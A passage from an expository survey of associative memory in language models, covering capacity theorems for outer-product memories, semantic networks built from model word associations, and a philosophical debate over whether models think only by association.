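$$Wk_j=\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,(k_i\cdot k_j)=v_j+\sum_{i\neq j}(k_i\cdot k_j)\,v_i$$

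Unless the keys are at right angles to one another, the other values leak into the answer, each in proportion to the overlap between its key and the cue. Suppose the memory holds two pairs, and the cosine of the angle between their keys is 0.3. Cueing with the first key gives

$$Wk_1=v_1+0.3\,v_2$$

A model can still give the right answer despite this interference, also called cross-talk. If the two values are unit vectors at right angles, the correct one scores 1 and the other 0.3, so a model that picks the highest score is right. But interference from several keys can add up to a wrong answer. Suppose the cue is the Eiffel Tower, stored with "Paris", and the memory also holds four Roman landmarks, all stored with "Rome", whose keys each overlap with the cue by 0.3. "Rome" then scores 1.2 and "Paris" only 1, so the model picks "Rome".

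One of the two standard remedies is to choose the matrix more carefully. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), which treats a layer of an image generator as an associative memory, describes Kohonen's solution. It uses the matrix that minimises the total squared error between the stored and recalled values. In the two-key example, this means replacing $k_1$ in the sum with $(k_1-0.3k_2)/0.91$ and $k_2$ with $(k_2-0.3k_1)/0.91$. The vector that replaces $k_1$ has an overlap of 1 with $k_1$ and 0 with $k_2$, so the leak disappears. Recall is perfect as long as no key is a linear combination of the others, which is possible only if there are no more pairs than the keys have dimensions. With more pairs, some error generally remains.

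The other remedy is a threshold. Bietti and colleagues point out that a feed-forward layer can subtract a constant from each match before setting negative results to zero. If the constant is 0.3, the Roman landmarks contribute nothing, while "Paris" still scores 0.7. This takes extra computation because the layer has to compare the cue with each key separately.

Some overlap between keys is worth keeping, though. In *TANSAR*, Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) built an outer-product memory that sits outside a language model and takes its keys from a sentence encoder, so related sentences get similar keys. This similarity makes related facts interfere, but they note that it also lets a reworded question retrieve the right value.

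In a transformer, the usual candidate for $W$ is the second feed-forward matrix. The key is the whole list of coefficients $(c_1,\dots,c_m)$ that a hidden state produces, and the value is the layer's output. Since a key is spread over thousands of hidden units, the matrix can hold more pairs than there are units. Most single units can therefore look meaningless even if the matrix stores associations.

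Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, prove that every feed-forward layer can be written as a memory of this kind. ("Hebbian" is another name for the outer-product rule.) Let $\phi(x)$ be the hidden activations for input $x$. For $F$ example inputs $x_i$ with outputs $y_i$, the layer's output for any input $z$ is

$$\mathrm{FFN}(z)=\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} y_i\;\phi(x_i)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\phi(z)$$

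where $\hat\Sigma$ is the average of $\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top$ and must be invertible. The factor $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$ corrects for overlap between keys, much as Kohonen's method does. Like the match between attention and Hopfield networks, this holds even for random weights. It also holds for examples the model never saw in training, so it doesn't show what a trained layer has stored.

### How many pairs fit

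A $d \times d$ matrix can store only $d$ pairs if the keys must be exactly orthogonal to one another, and the values likewise. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that it can store about $d^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the keys and values are random unit vectors and the correct answer only has to score higher than every other. The plain outer-product sum is enough to reach this number. A feed-forward layer with $m$ hidden units can store about $md$ pairs. In both cases storage grows in proportion to the number of weights, as it did in earlier experiments with transformers trained on lists of facts.

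The gain comes from how the interference spreads. With $n$ random pairs, the leaked values add up to a vector of length about $\sqrt{n/d}$. For 10,000 pairs in 1,000 dimensions, this is about 3.2, so the noise is about three times as long as the value being retrieved. Abdulla and colleagues prove that no choice of keys can avoid noise on this scale. But the noise points in a roughly random direction, so it changes the score of any one candidate answer by only about $\sqrt{n}/d$, here 0.1, while the correct answer scores about 1.

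The correct answer has to beat the luckiest of its competitors, however, and the largest of $n$ random scores is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ times the typical one. Setting that equal to 1 gives a limit:

$$d^2 = 2\,n\ln n$$

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved that this is the exact threshold for large memories. If $d^2$ is larger by any fixed percentage, some matrix almost certainly recalls every pair, and if it is smaller by any fixed percentage, almost certainly none does. For $d = 1{,}000$, the formula gives about 46,500 pairs. The plain outer-product sum needs a constant of 8 instead of 2, which reduces this to about 13,200. With a constant of 2, the sum works for most keys but fails for a few, so Barnfield and colleagues reserve a small share of the dimensions to correct those failures.

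Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, independently derived the same threshold with methods from statistical physics. They also explain how the best matrix beats the outer-product rule. Under the rule, the scores of correct answers vary widely, so some are higher than necessary and others too low. The best matrix puts each correct score just above that of its strongest competitor. In their simulations, memories of moderate size stored somewhat more than the formula predicts.

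A feed-forward layer can store more associations than a single matrix with the same embedding size, because its hidden units can shrink small overlaps. In the proof by Nichani and colleagues, a random hidden layer has roughly the effect of raising each overlap to a power, so that 0.3 becomes 0.027 when cubed. Krotov and Hopfield increased the capacity of the Hopfield network in the same way. Garcia and colleagues improved on this with a layer that stores $F$ facts in roughly $F\log F$ weights, the minimum for any method. Storing one fact per hidden unit would take far more weights, about 8.4 million per layer for 4,096 facts in the model that Geva and colleagues studied.

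A transformer could also store facts in its attention weights. Nichani and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer that reads a subject and a relation hidden among irrelevant tokens and must give the matching answer. It can reach perfect accuracy if it has roughly as many attention weights, or roughly as many feed-forward weights, as there are facts, so a model could trade one kind of storage for the other. The researchers also found that a simplified version first learns which answers fit the relation, so that it would answer any question about a capital with some capital, and later learns to use the subject.

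Capacity theorems establish how much a model's weights can store, but training might not find those weights. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for a one-layer transformer with random embeddings. Earlier analyses of training had often assumed exactly orthogonal embeddings, which rules out interference. Vural and colleagues followed three steps of training on a task where the model has to find the one marked token among many in a prompt and return its partner.

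Smaller embeddings store more associations per weight but make the task harder to learn, because overlap between tokens blurs the training signal. The quantities trade off multiplicatively, so more examples, larger embeddings or a wider hidden layer can make up for a larger vocabulary or longer prompts. With short prompts, the model reached near-optimal storage from about as many examples as it takes to see every token once. With long prompts, it needed either more examples or larger-than-optimal embeddings. Vural and colleagues prove that part of this extra requirement is unavoidable for any method that learns only from the gradients of the untrained model, and they saw similar scaling when they trained for longer.

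### Where real models depart from the theory

The theorems assume that embeddings are random, but trained embeddings are not. Giorlandino and colleagues show that if the embeddings are only stretched along certain directions, the matrix can compensate and capacity stays the same. Clusters of related tokens are more damaging. In the construction by Garcia and colleagues, the number of weights needed grows with the square of the product of three penalties: one for crowded keys, one for crowded values, and one for cases where facts with similar keys also have easily confused values. Doubling that product quadruples the number of weights the layer needs.

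Different facts can also have the same answer. The theorem of Nichani and colleagues for a single matrix requires a different answer for every key, and without this condition the capacity can fall from about $d^2$ to about $d$. This is because leaks accumulate when the same value is stored many times, as with the Roman landmarks. A feed-forward layer can handle shared answers, but in their construction its width must be at least about the number of facts that have the same answer.

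Another assumption is that the cue arrives intact. In a transformer, the feed-forward layer gets its cue from attention, which mixes in information from other tokens. When Garcia and colleagues placed fact-storing layers inside a one-layer transformer, a layer that recalled every fact from clean cues still made errors. It became reliable only when the correct answer scored clearly higher than the alternatives. The noise grew with the number of irrelevant tokens, and real prompts contain many of them.

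*GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) reports that the output vectors of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, are nearly at right angles to one another. This gives some support to the account in which each hidden unit stores its own pair, but it doesn't settle whether the cues overlap, which is what matters for a matrix that holds many pairs at once.

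In *How Linearly Associative Are Memories in Large Language Models?*, Gupta, Sindhu and Anumanchipalli (2025) treated the second feed-forward matrix of GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama 2 7B as an outer-product memory and measured the angles between the activation vectors that serve as its keys. The keys for randomly chosen tokens were fairly close to right angles, so the stored associations should interfere little with one another. But the keys overlapped significantly more when the tokens were the subjects of factual statements.

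The 2023 blocking experiments found that feed-forward layers add factual information at the subject. The theory's assumption of separate keys thus holds least well for the tokens that matter most to factual recall. Recall may still work, because a trained matrix need not be a plain sum of outer products, and Kohonen's method shows that a well-chosen matrix can separate overlapping keys. The overlap is a bigger problem for changing a fact after training. Adding an outer product to the matrix also changes its output for every key that resembles the new one, and Gupta and colleagues warn that edits may therefore alter related knowledge.

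## Language models as networks of linked concepts

The overlap between the keys of related subjects also suggests that a language model can be described as a semantic network. Work on associative memory starts from a model's equations and weights, whereas researchers who treat models as semantic networks mostly study what models write, much as psychologists infer the organisation of human memory from what people say.

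### Benzon's holographic memory

Bill Benzon, who has studied language and cognition for decades, argues that a language model contains a conceptual ontology, an organised system of the kinds of things that exist and how they relate. Part of his evidence is that ChatGPT could move a story to a different setting and adjust the details consistently while keeping the plot's abstract structure. Benzon divides meaning into a speaker's intention, the connection between words and the physical world, and the relations among concepts. In his view, a chatbot has only the relations, and their overall pattern is the ontology. This comes close to a semantic network, in which a concept gets its meaning from its links to other concepts. Benzon hasn't extracted the ontology from a model, and calls for software that could.

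In *Are (at least some) Large Language Models Holographic Memory Stores?*, Benzon proposes that a model's memory works like a hologram. To make a hologram, a photographer splits a laser beam in two. One beam bounces off the object onto a photographic plate. The other, the reference beam, goes straight to the plate, which records how the two interfere. Shining the reference beam through the plate later recreates the image. Every part of the plate carries information about the whole scene, and one plate can hold several images, each with its own reference beam. Benzon suggests that a model's weights similarly superimpose all its training texts, that the prompt acts as the reference beam, and that the model goes through its entire memory each time it produces a piece of text.

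The comparison fits the matrix memories of 1972 better than it fits a trained transformer. Each adjustment to a transformer's weights during training depends on the earlier ones, so training doesn't simply add texts together. Many recent models also use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Benzon offers the idea in quick, provisional notes, as a metaphor that may turn out to be more than a metaphor.

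Benzon also tested how ChatGPT recalls Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, and published all the replies in *Entry points into the memory stream* (2023). After checking that ChatGPT recognised the speech, Benzon typed in twelve fragments of it, each in a new session. ChatGPT named the speech for all four fragments that began a sentence, though it wrongly placed two of them in the opening line. Four more fragments came from inside a sentence and followed its phrase boundaries. ChatGPT named the speech for three of these, but for two of them it quoted the closing lines, which don't contain the fragment. It didn't recognise the fourth, "to dedicate a portion of that field", and instead suggested using the field for a community garden or a playground.

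The last four fragments, such as "fought here have thus", crossed a phrase boundary, and ChatGPT recognised none of them. For three of them, Benzon then hinted that the words came from a very well-known speech. ChatGPT named the Gettysburg Address each time but still had trouble finding the fragment in it.

In these informal trials, a few words were enough for ChatGPT to give the name, date and occasion of a speech, which is recall from a partial cue. ChatGPT could also identify a text without being able to locate the fragment in it, so identifying and locating seem to be separate abilities. Benzon ran each prompt once, and a chatbot's replies vary between sessions, so the trials show that these results can occur but not how often.

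The effect of phrase boundaries is harder to interpret. People often quote the opening of a famous sentence by itself but rarely a fragment like "fought here have thus", so the successful cues may just have been more familiar. The hint alone might have led ChatGPT to the Gettysburg Address, and Benzon didn't try it without a fragment or with a fragment of another speech. A chatbot trained to be helpful may also ask what a stray fragment means even when the underlying model could have continued it correctly. If the boundaries do matter, the comparison to a hologram doesn't obviously explain why. Researchers have since given language models more precise tests of associative recall from psychology, such as those for the fan effect and false memories.

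### Building a network from free associations

A semantic network needs nodes and links, and Benzon's trials don't provide either. Psychologists usually get them from free association, in which a person sees a cue word and gives the first words that come to mind. If 20 people in 100 answer "cat" to the cue "dog", the network gets a link of weight 20 from "dog" to "cat". The largest English collection, the Small World of Words, contains responses to 12,282 cues. For each cue, 100 people gave up to three words each.

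Abramski, Improta and colleagues (2024), in *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms*, gave the same cues to three models: Mistral, Llama 3 and Anthropic's Haiku. They gave each model every cue 100 times, to stand in for 100 people, and asked for the first three words it associated with the cue. They then built one network from the human responses and one from each model's. They ignored the direction of links and dropped words that don't appear in WordNet, a large electronic dictionary, along with any link that only one person or one run of the model had produced.

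They checked the networks by simulating priming. More activation should reach "nurse" from "doctor" than from "doctrine". At every step, each active node keeps half of its activation and divides the other half among its neighbours in proportion to the link weights. If "doctor" starts with 100 units and its only links are to "nurse" (weight 30) and "hospital" (weight 20), then after one step "doctor" has 50 units, "nurse" has 30 and "hospital" has 20. The process then repeats from all three nodes.

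Abramski and colleagues ran this on 50 target words, each with one related and one unrelated prime, and compared the activation that reached the target with people's reaction times from an earlier experiment. A negative correlation means people responded faster when more activation reached the target.

| Network | Different responses given | Human links missing from it | Correlation with reaction time |
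|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 116,640 | – | −0.626 |
| Mistral | 41,369 | 69% | −0.615 |
| Llama 3 | 105,367 | 70% | −0.614 |
| Haiku | 15,275 | 84% | −0.662 |

(The third column counts only links between words that both networks contain.)

All three model networks predicted the reaction times about as well as the human network did. Haiku's did best, although it lacked 84% of the human links. Since networks with such different links can pass this check equally well, passing it is little evidence that any particular link is right. The word pairs were also so easy to separate that almost any sensible network would manage it. For example, the related prime for "coral" was "reef" and the unrelated one was "snob". For all 50 targets, the difference in human reaction times was large, at least 0.68 on a standardised scale. The check also can't show that activation spreads this way inside Mistral or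 Haiku, because the reaction times are human.

In a harder comparison, the models matched people less closely. Xiao, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-likeness of LLMs in the Mental Lexicon*, collected over a million trials each from two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. When they measured how related two words were by following random paths through each network, the results closely resembled those from human associations. They also counted how often each word was given as a response to any cue, which in people predicts how fast they recognise the word. The models' counts predicted human reaction times significantly less well than the human counts did. The models' networks were also more tightly clustered (a word's neighbours were more often neighbours of each other), and their responses were less varied.

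How varied a model's responses are depends partly on temperature, a setting that is separate from what the model has stored. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, point out that Abramski and colleagues didn't report the temperature they used. For their own study, Rodriguez and colleagues collected new associations to 490 cues from three models at four temperatures. For the cue "beach", 47% of people first answered "sand", and people gave 30 different first answers in total. At a temperature of 1, Mistral first answered "sand" in 49% of runs, Llama in 31%, and the larger Qwen model in all 100 runs. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the larger model behaves like one very typical person repeated 100 times.

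Raising the temperature made the models' responses more varied and less typical. At a temperature of zero, a model would repeat the same three words on every run, so each cue would contribute at most three links. Changing the temperature doesn't change the weights, so the number of links in such a network depends on the temperature as well as the model. Like people, all three models tended to answer rare cues with more common words and abstract cues with more concrete ones, and temperature had little effect on either tendency.

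### Associations and categories

Free associations give only bare links. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, compared them with more structured kinds of link. The title refers to a popular division of human thinking into a fast, associative System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. They built a network with three layers for people, and another for each of two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B:

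- The association layer, representing System 1, came from the free associations described above.
- The definition layer linked each word to the words in its definition, such as "doctor" to "medicine" and "licensed".
- The category layer linked each word to its synonyms, its antonyms, and the categories above and below it, such as "doctor" to "cardiologist".

They then tested whether any two layers could be merged without losing much information about how the words were connected. All three layers had to stay separate in the human network, but the association and category layers could be merged in both models. This seems to be because the models often gave an associated word when asked for a category relation. The word "chair" has no antonym, for example, but the models tended to supply one, such as "table". Words in the category layer had an average of 6 links in the human network, 8 in Llama's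 and 18 in Mistral's.

The researchers also used these networks to measure gender stereotypes. They activated words such as "woman" and "man" and recorded how much activation reached 172 words with stereotyped associations, such as "nurse" and "engineer". In the human network, stereotypes were stronger in the association layer than in the other two, as one would expect if definitions and categories counteract careless associations. Neither model showed a consistent pattern. In Llama's definition layer, for instance, professions were on average closer to the male words, whether or not they were stereotypically male.

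Abramski and colleagues conclude that these models may lack some of the relational knowledge people have. But the comparison is uneven, because the human definitions and categories came from WordNet, which lexicographers compiled and edited, while the models answered prompts with no chance to revise. If a researcher pressed ordinary people for the opposite of "chair", some would probably say "table" too. The human result on bias has the same problem, since it compares what the public says quickly with what dictionary writers say carefully. Abramski and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts might have given different networks. Both models are also far weaker than current ones. The experiment does show that asking a model for a particular type of link doesn't guarantee getting one, since some of the links labelled "antonym" were only associations.

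### Kinney's graphs

Kinney also asked for typed links to build 32 networks from Gemini 1.5. For each word, Kinney listed all the others in the prompt and asked the model which were related to it and how. One answer, for example, gave "abdomen" as "part of" both "stomach" and "body", although the first link is backwards. Kinney repeated the procedure with two versions of the model, four temperatures and four limits on answer length.

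The test against human reaction times controlled for differences between participants and for how many trials each had already done. But it used only the number of links on the shortest path between two words, not the labels on those links, so an error such as the one about the stomach would not affect the result. Its success is therefore again evidence for a network of unlabelled associations.

The smaller model's graphs apparently did better because they were denser. All but one had a path between every two words, and no shortest path was longer than five links. None of the larger model's graphs connected every pair, and the longest of their shortest paths had eight to ten links. People responded to pairs that were unconnected in the worst-predicting graph about as fast as to close neighbours, so that graph was probably missing links that matter to people. The smaller model was also far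 less accurate, with about 25% of its links including a word that wasn't on the list, compared with 6% for the larger model.

Kinney speculates that people may build their own semantic networks by linking concepts quickly and indiscriminately, which is closer to what the smaller model does than to careful reasoning. That goes well beyond the data, as Kinney partly recognises. The experiment used a single family of models and didn't compare its graphs with ones built from human associations. It does show that a model can be more accurate about how concepts are related but worse at predicting human priming, which is how quickly one word brings another to mind.

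### Whether a model uses the network it writes out

The main objection to Kinney's study, and to all the others, is that a model may not use the network it writes out. It might store no links, compare two words only when prompted, and write down the result. Kinney answers that the networks are already latent in the weights and that the prompts only make them explicit. But the same weights produced 16 different graphs under different settings. These could be partial copies of a single underlying graph, in which case determining which links belong to it would require evidence other than the model's answers.

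Evidence that a model's answers might not reflect one stable structure appeared in 2023. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, studied 30 concepts, half of them tools and half reptiles or amphibians. They estimated how similar the concepts were by three methods:

- listing each concept's features and checking which other concepts shared them
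- choosing which of two words was closer in meaning to a third
- rating the similarity of each pair from 1 to 7

In people, the three methods gave similar results. Distances between concepts from one method accounted for 72% to 96% of the variation in distances from another, even though the feature lists came from Dutch speakers in Belgium and the other judgements came from people recruited online in English.

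The methods agreed less well for GPT-3, a model from 2020. The structure from its similarity ratings accounted for less than half of the variation in the structures from its other answers. Suresh and colleagues suggested that people have a conceptual core that changes little from task to task, while a transformer computes each word's hidden state from the surrounding text and may have no such core, in which case there would be no single network to find. However, GPT-3's feature lists and its choices between words agreed at 72%, the same level as the least consistent pair of human methods. Most of the inconsistency came from the numerical ratings, so the model may just have been bad at using the scale.

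Comparisons of network shape also depend on the task. In 2025 Wang and colleagues built networks from lists of animals that models had named. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reports that these networks were less clustered than human ones, with longer paths and a sharper division into separate groups. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) describes the same result as a more rigid organisation of meaning. But Xiao and colleagues had used free associations and found that models' networks were more clustered than human ones. The models and measures differed, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they make it hard to say whether language models in general have looser or tighter networks than people.

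Researchers can look inside a language model, as they can't with a person, and compare what they find with its behaviour. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, did this for eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common nouns and more than 17.5 million trials of two tasks. In free association, a model was given one noun and wrote five associated words, and the researchers repeated this 126 times per noun. In forced choice, it was given a noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. After 313 trials, the noun had appeared with each of the other 4,999 exactly once. Both tasks gave about 600 usable responses for each noun.

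They then treated two nouns as similar if they drew similar responses. Let $b_i$ be the list of how often noun $i$ drew each possible response, adjusted so that responses common to many nouns count for less. The behavioural similarity of nouns $i$ and $j$ is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

$$S(i,j)=\frac{b_i\cdot b_j}{\lVert b_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}$$

"Dog" and "cat" are thus similar if both tend to draw "pet". The researchers measured the similarity of the nouns' hidden states with the same cosine formula, layer by layer, and calculated how well the two sets of similarities agreed over 500,000 pairs of nouns. For comparison, they did the same with the average hidden-state similarities of the other seven models, and with those from two older language systems. These are the correlations, averaged over all layers and models:

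| Source of the similarities | Correlation with the model's hidden states |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other models | 0.74 |
| The model's forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText, an older set of fixed word vectors | 0.20 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

A correlation of 0.18 corresponds to about 3% of the variation in hidden-state similarity, and one of 0.43 to about 18%. A model's free associations, from which most of the networks described above are built, therefore reveal less about its hidden states than fixed word vectors from a different system do. This strongly supports the objection, at least for networks built from free association.

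Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap between the two tasks to the kind of data each produces. In free association, a model can answer with any word, so most pairs of nouns share few or no responses. If "justice" shares no responses with either "hammer" or "soup", the formula gives zero for both pairs, even if the hidden states of one pair are much more alike. In forced choice, the responses all come from the same 5,000 nouns, and the model has to consider each of them against the cue. Nouns therefore share far more responses, and the formula can rank distant pairs as well as close ones. The advantage of forced choice was largest for abstract nouns, such as words for feelings, and smaller for plants, animals and food.

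Free association came closer to forced choice on close neighbours, which are the pairs a semantic network is meant to connect. Schiekiera and colleagues took the five nouns nearest to each noun in the hidden states and counted how many were also among its five nearest in the behavioural data. The overlap was 18% for free association and 20% for forced choice, so most of the difference between the tasks concerned distantly related words. Still, each task missed about four in five of a noun's closest neighbours in the hidden states, while the average of the other models identified about half of them.

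That average is also a reason to interpret the 0.43 cautiously. Models trained on similar text end up with similar hidden states, so a model's choices could match its own hidden states only because they match those of other models too. To test this, the researchers predicted hidden-state similarities for nouns they had held back. Predictions based only on the other models and the two older systems explained 56.9% of the variation. Adding the model's own behaviour raised this to 58.7%, and nearly all of the gain came from forced choice. A model's choices therefore carry some information about its own organisation, but not much beyond what other models already provide.

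The hidden-state structure used for comparison also varies with context. Forced choice correlated at 0.35 with hidden states averaged over 50 ordinary sentences per noun, and at 0.46 with hidden states taken from the task's own instructions. This fits Suresh and colleagues' suggestion that the relations among a model's concepts shift with context, although the shift here is modest.

Even a perfect match would not prove the semantic network view. Similarity between hidden states has a degree but no label, so it can't show whether a model has typed links. Other researchers have looked for such links as linear maps between hidden states. Two nouns can also be linked without being similar, as "dog" and "leash" are, and the comparison of response lists could miss such a link. The results are also only correlations. Schiekiera and colleagues propose altering or removing particular activations and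 seeing whether the model's choices and associations change as predicted. If weakening whatever represents "doctor" also made the model less likely to produce "nurse" and "hospital" but did not affect "leash", that would be much better evidence that the model uses the links it writes out.

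## The argument that language models think only by association

Even an accurate semantic network shows only which concepts a model relates, not how the model gets from one thought to the next, if it has thoughts at all. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) argue that if language models think, they probably do so only by association, so that one thought brings on another without being a reason for it.

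Gottlieb and colleagues were replying to Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, who argued in 2024 that language models don't think. Stoljar and Zhang held that anything that thinks is mostly rational, meaning that most of its inferences are correct. They said a language model would fail this standard because its premises would be about patterns in text, not the world. Gottlieb and colleagues reject the claim that a thinker must be mostly rational. A mathematics teacher who marks a student's inference wrong still accepts that the student made one, and making inferences is a way of thinking, so something irrational can still think. They add that a system that makes no inferences, and so is neither rational nor irrational, might still think by association.

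Their thesis depends on an assumption they don't defend, that models have mental states that represent the world. They ask only how a model moves from one such state to another.

### Stored links and rules

Someone who hears "salt" tends to think of pepper. Mandelbaum and Millière (2025) set out the standard account of such links in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*. Two concepts form an associative structure if activating one activates the other with no rule or further thought in between. The link itself has no meaning. A person who thinks of birds and then of flying hasn't yet thought that birds fly, which would ascribe flying to birds.

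An inference works differently, according to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2019), in *Non-Inferential Transitions*. On their account, the thoughts involved must have separable parts, as sentences do. A rule built into the mind must lead from one thought to the next because of how those parts fit together, and nothing else may intervene. From "the weather is bad" and "if the weather is bad, the game is cancelled", a person infers that the game is cancelled. The same rule leads from "the apple is wax" and "if the apple is wax, it is inedible" to the conclusion that the apple is inedible:

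$$F(x),\quad \text{if } F(x) \text{ then } G(x)\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; G(x)$$

One rule covers every choice of $F$ and $G$, whereas association needs a separate link for each pair. Association also ignores logical form. The thought "that is not a brown cow" activates whatever is linked to "brown" and "cow", just as it would without the "not".

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the inference that a neural network must have an associative mind because it consists of units joined by weighted connections. Such a network can run a program that follows formal rules, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that many people who think the human mind runs such a program also think the brain is an associative network. Brösamle's proof that exact-match transformers can simulate an ordinary computer supports the same point about transformers. So even if attention and feed-forward layers are associative memories,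 it doesn't follow that a model thinks by association.

Whether a transition between thoughts is associative depends on its cause, not on the form of the thoughts. Someone might go from "this coffee shop is cold" to "Russia should annex Idaho" merely because they associate Idaho with cold. Both thoughts are complete propositions, but no rule connects them.

### Testing a transition by trying to change it

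Gottlieb and colleagues look for that cause by testing what changes the transition, a method they adapt from Eric Mandelbaum's work. Associations don't respond to reasons. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, will feel sick at its smell even after learning that poison on the fish was the cause. Offering someone $50,000 to stop associating salt with pepper wouldn't break the association.

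According to Mandelbaum, only extinction and counterconditioning change an association. In extinction, one item repeatedly appears without the other, so a dog that salivates at a bell stops doing so after hearing it many times without getting food. Counterconditioning attaches the opposite value to something, as when a person who likes ducks repeatedly encounters them paired with something unpleasant.

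When psychologists have applied this sort of test to people, the results have often counted against association. In one set of experiments, people read about a man who broke into a building and appeared to ransack it, and then learned that he was saving people from a fire. Their implicit attitude toward him, a quick evaluation that people may not be able to report, changed immediately. Many psychologists had treated such attitudes as associations, but a bare association should have needed many repetitions to change.

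Applied to language models, the argument has two premises:

1. If only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a transition, and rational considerations can't, then the transition is probably associative.
2. Only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a language model's transitions.

It follows that a model's transitions, if it has any, are probably associative. Gottlieb and colleagues defend the second premise by going through four ways of changing what a model does.

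The first is continued pre-training, in which the model keeps learning to predict text. They imagine a model that always predicts "furiously" after "sleep" because it was trained only on the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Further training on Wikipedia, where "sleep" appears many times without "furiously", gradually removes this association, which they classify as extinction.

The second is fine-tuning on human ratings. A model trained on a lot of internet forum text may answer users with "that's a stupid question". Raters give such replies low scores, and training adjusts the weights until the model stops producing them. Gottlieb and colleagues call this counterconditioning because the low score discourages a behaviour as a negative value does in an animal, though the model doesn't have to feel anything.

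The third is changing the temperature. This can alter how a model words its answer to "Where is Paris?", but it doesn't target the transition from that question to France. They compare it to electrodes that make a person think of food whenever that person tries to solve an equation. The electrodes could disrupt inferences and associations equally well, so the disruption wouldn't reveal which kind of transition the person had been making.

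The fourth is chatting, which they admit is the hardest case.

### Whether a prompt can persuade a model

A language model can respond to what look like reasons when a user gives them, and it can learn a pattern from the prompt. If the prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, the model will pair 4 with 9, apparently having worked out that $y = 2x + 1$. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this doesn't look much like associative learning, but they still deny that chatting with a model changes it rationally.

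Gottlieb and colleagues' main argument is about what it takes to act on a reason. Good health is a reason to eat vegetables, but it isn't the reason of someone who eats them only to please their parents. Likewise, "Baltimore is not in Texas" is a reason to stop thinking that Baltimore is the capital of Texas, but it can be the model's own reason only if the model believes it. They hold that a model's beliefs, if it has any, depend on its weights, which don't change during a conversation, so the model can't come to believe what the user tells it. They argue that their conclusion holds whether a person's reasons are beliefs, propositions or facts, because on all three theories a person must at least believe something for it to be their reason.

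This argument depends heavily on treating beliefs as long-term states. Earlier in the paper, Gottlieb and colleagues also count momentary judgements as thoughts, and these needn't be stored in the weights. A model's hidden states and its stored keys and values change with every prompt, and they affect everything it writes next. If a person with severe amnesia followed an argument, changed their mind and forgot the conversation within minutes, nobody would conclude that they had only been associating.

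Gottlieb and colleagues present their approach as based on behaviour, but the argument from frozen weights implies that nothing a model did in a conversation could count as rational change.

Suppose a model asserts that $n^2+n+17$ is prime for every whole number $n$, and a user replies that $n=16$ gives 289, which is $17\times17$. The model might withdraw the claim because one counterexample refutes a general statement, or because it withdraws claims whenever a user objects. A fair test would also include a false objection worded the same way, such as one that wrongly says $n=15$ gives a composite number, 257. A model that withdrew the claim only after the correct objection would be responding to whether the objection was sound. The test should use many unfamiliar claims, since this formula may be in a model's training data.

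In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Buckner gives a reason to keep pressing the false objection. He writes that if a user keeps telling a language model it is wrong, the model will often switch back and forth between incompatible positions indefinitely. We would expect this if the model changed its position because the user objected, regardless of what the objection said. But Buckner limits the description to models like GPT-3 and BERT, and says it may not fit later ones.

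A model that passed would meet the standard that psychologists applied to implicit attitudes, because a single relevant statement would have changed its response at once. It would still fail the standard of Gottlieb and colleagues, because its weights would be the same afterwards. The first standard seems better suited to telling inference from association, because the second concerns whether the change lasts.

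Gottlieb and colleagues also consider a weaker idea of rational change, in which a prompt need only redirect the model's attention. They borrow the philosopher Susanna Siegel's account, in which attention is open to rational criticism only if the conclusion of an inference controls it. For example, an employer attends irrationally if a conclusion drawn from prejudice leads them to look only at certain parts of a CV. Applying this account to a model requires knowing whether the model makes inferences, which is the original question. Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that chatting provides no evidence either way. But the second premise is true only if reasons can't change a model's transitions, and a lack of evidence doesn't establish that.

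### Whether training is conditioning

Besides using human ratings, a developer can reward a model for correct reasoning, for instance whenever a computer accepts its proof. By the standard of Gottlieb and colleagues, this is probably conditioning too, because the reward encourages whatever behaviour earned it. Operant conditioning, in which an animal learns from the consequences of its actions, is a closer match than counterconditioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Associationist Theories of Thought* point out that learning from consequences has always fitted awkwardly with the simplest associationism, in which the strength of a link depends only on how often two things have occurred together.

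Even if training is a form of conditioning, that doesn't settle whether the model has learned only associations. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a child whose father always makes dinner as soon as he gets home. The child might learn to associate his arrival with dinner, or might learn the proposition that if Daddy is home, dinner will come soon, which can then serve as a premise. Similarly, rewarding a model for proofs could strengthen many memorised moves or a general rule, and a general rule would earn rewards on problems where the memorised moves failed.

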